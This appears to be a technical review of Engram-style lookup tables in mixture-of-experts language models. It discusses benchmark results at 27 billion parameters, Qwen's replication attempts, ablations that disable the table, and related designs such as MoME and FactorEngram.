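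The improvement supports the view that experts act partly as memory. A table can only store and return vectors, so some experts were evidently using capacity for storage and retrieval that a table does better. But the loss rose again as more of the budget went to the table, so experts must also do something that a table can't, which Cheng and colleagues identify as computation that depends on context.

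However, the lower loss could come largely from completing stock phrases, such as predicting "Great" after "Alexander the", rather than from recalling the kind of facts that quizzes ask about.

### Benchmarks at 27 billion parameters

Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. To make room for a table with 5.7 billion parameters, they cut the routed experts per layer from 72 to 55. A third model kept the 55 experts but had a table with 18.5 billion parameters.

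| Test | Dense, 4.1 billion | MoE, 26.7 billion | Engram, 26.7 billion | Change from MoE | Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (general exam) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 | 60.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam) | 46.9 | 58.0 | 62.7 | +4.7 | 63.3 |
| CCPM (matching Chinese poetry) | 72.2 | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 | 87.7 |
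| ARC Challenge | 59.3 | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 | 76.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 | 57.5 |
| WinoGrande | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | +0.2 | 68.1 |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | +2.2 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 | 38.4 |

The comparison between the two models with 26.7 billion parameters is well controlled. Both have the same depth and width, use 3.8 billion parameters per token, and were trained on the same text in the same order. Engram's extra matrices add some computation, probably 1% to 2% of the active weights, judging by the listed dimensions. The table's learning rate was also five times the normal one. The paper gives one score per model, without a range from repeated runs, so small differences could be noise. The 3.4-point gain on MMLU reported in the abstract is actually the gain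 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. The gain on MMLU itself was 3.0 points.

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that reasoning gained even more than knowledge, which is surprising for a memory module. BBH and ARC Challenge did gain more than MMLU, although ARC Challenge also tests knowledge of scientific facts. The pattern does not hold across the whole table. Mathematics gained less than MMLU, WinoGrande hardly changed, and the largest gain was in matching Chinese poetry, which probably depends heavily on familiar phrases.

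The small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA are the most relevant results for recall. If recall depends on total parameters, moving 5.7 billion of them from experts to a table shouldn't change it much, and it didn't. A parameter in a table appears to add about as much recall as one in an expert.

Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters without changing the experts added 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.8 on PopQA. Judging by the gains from the dense model to the MoE model, this increase in total size should have added about 3.3 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on PopQA. The table may therefore be better suited to obscure facts than to well-known ones, though these differences are small. Programming scores fell, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to too little training for a table of that size.

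### Why a table might help with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues argue that looking up phrases leaves more layers free for reasoning. A model without a table needs several layers to assemble the meaning of a name. In an example they cite from earlier research, the first two layers represent "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a country, layers 4 and 5 represent it as a royal title, and only layer 6 represents it as a particular person. A table can supply much of that meaning at layer 2.

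They support this account with two measurements. When they converted each layer's vectors directly into predictions, the Engram model got close to its final prediction in earlier layers than the MoE model did. They also found that the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those around layer 12 of the MoE model. But they made this second comparison on the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the shift of seven layers doesn't imply a similar shift in the middle of a calculation.

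The table may also handle connections between neighboring words, leaving more attention for distant ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this on long texts by comparing an Engram model with an MoE model that had the same pretraining loss. When asked to find several pieces of information planted in a long text, the Engram model was 97.0% accurate, compared with 84.2% for the MoE model.

Experiments by Alibaba's Qwen team cast doubt on the explanation based on depth. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the effect of adding a similar table at different layers. The loss was 1.585 without a table and 1.541 with one at either layer 2 or layer 25. Average benchmark scores were 45.4 without the table, 47.9 with it at layer 2 and 47.4 with it at layer 25. A table at layer 25 comes too late to spare the early layers any work, so freeing up those layers can account for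 only a small part of the gain in these models. In a smaller, 12-layer model, however, Cheng and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper than layer 2.

The Qwen team also repeated the trade between experts and table with a fixed number of total parameters.

| Share of parameters in the table | Loss | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.202 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 46.0 |
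| 10% | 1.200 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 45.6 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 73.7 | 46.6 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

The loss was again lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in the table, but the benchmark gains didn't reappear. The BBH score, which had risen by 5 points in the DeepSeek experiment, fell slightly. Longer training may explain the difference, since the Qwen team used 300 training tokens per active parameter and Cheng and colleagues used about 69. If a table mainly helps a model learn common phrases sooner, longer training would let the experts catch up. The U-shaped loss is now well supported, but the evidence that exchanging experts for a table improves reasoning comes from only one pair of models.

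Adding a table without removing any experts gave clearer benefits, although they differed by subject. The C-Eval score was 66.9 with no table and kept rising as the Qwen team enlarged the table tenfold, from 71.8 to 74.9. The GSM8K score rose from 59.2 to 65.1 with the smallest table but fell to 63.0 with the largest. The GSM8K pattern resembles what Nakamura and colleagues saw when they added experts. Their explanation, that each expert gets less training text, can't apply here because the number of experts stayed the same.

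### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also blocked the table's output in the finished Engram model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% (TriviaQA) and 44% of their normal level. Scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text provided, stayed at 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts.

That conclusion is too strong. Without its table, the Engram model scores about 15 points on TriviaQA, which is 29% of its normal level and less than half the score of the dense model with 4.1 billion parameters. But it still has about 21 billion parameters, and they are unlikely to contain so much less knowledge than a small dense model. More probably, the remaining layers learned during training to rely on the table to identify names, and can't retrieve the facts they hold without it. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching off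 the table puts the model in a state it was never trained in.

Two released models have tables of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model from September 2026 with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in Engram. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion and 51 billion, respectively. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of setting every row of the tables to zero.

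| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 → 15.6 | 39.6 → 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 → 68.4 | 75.4 → 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 → 23.4 | 32.9 → 27.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam) | 89.5 → 81.4 | 88.8 → 84.3 |

The answers remained well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Both models kept over 80% of their TriviaQA scores, so they can recall many well-known facts without the table. Recall of obscure facts fell far more. DeepSeek's model lost 70% of its PopQA score, although the table contains only 26% of the model's parameters.

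A gentler intervention by Chen and colleagues is more informative because it leaves the table working. They compressed its values from about eight bits each to about one, which makes every row less precise without erasing it. DeepSeek's PopQA score fell by 3.9 points. It fell by 6.2 points on the quarter of questions about the least popular subjects and by 1.5 on the quarter about the most popular. The TriviaQA score didn't fall. When they used the compressed rows only to compute the gates, the PopQA score stayed level, so the loss came from the change to the rows' content.

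One of the questions asks who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. With the full table, the model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, and with the blurred one it answered Ellen Gilchrist. The gate was only 0.035 at "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so the model drew mostly on the rows for the rare title. Those rows may contain a link to Burgess, or they may contain just enough to identify the book, with the author's name stored in the experts. Copying the rows for one title into a question about another, as in activation patching, would help distinguish these possibilities.

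Recall in DeepSeek's models also fits the pattern of total size. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the pretrained versions scored as follows:

- **V4-Flash**, with 284 billion parameters and no table: 30.1
- **V4.1-Flash**, with 748 billion including the table: 42.3
- **V4-Pro**, with 1.6 trillion and no table: 55.2

If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, a line through the scores of the two models without tables gives an estimate for V4.1-Flash of about 40 if its size excludes the table and 44 if it includes it. The actual score is between the two. This is only a rough check, because DeepSeek also changed the training data and much of the architecture.

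### Letting context choose the entry

Several other designs try to overcome the limits of a fixed address. *FactorEngram* (2026) keeps the address fixed but lets the context adjust what the model takes from the row stored there. According to Chen and colleagues, it builds each row from a shared set of vectors and gives each vector its own gate, so the model can use one part of a row and suppress another. They also describe Lngram, which computes addresses from the model's internal vectors instead of the input tokens. Both designs outperform Engram with the same number of parameters.

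*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) combines the two kinds of address. The token selects a row with several slots, and a small router uses the token's vector to choose among them. The word "python" can then lead to one slot in a text about programming and another in a text about snakes. The paper compares this design with a table of two-token phrases in small models, with 151 million parameters in each table. The loss was 0.8785 bits per byte of text with no table, 0.8636 with the phrase table and 0.8610 with the best version of MoME. MoME's gain over the phrase table could come from distinguishing the senses of words, without any improvement in factual recall.

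Wang's design addresses the problem of reworded questions more directly. Every token has its own entries, each with a key, and the entries for the last 512 tokens stay available. The model compares the current token's vector with their keys, and the 32 best matches contribute to the output. At the end of "Ireland's seat of government is the city of", the model can still use the entries for "Ireland". In a model with 1.65 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 3.018 to 2.999. Wang measured only loss and did not test whether the model also recalls the same fact more reliably across different wordings.
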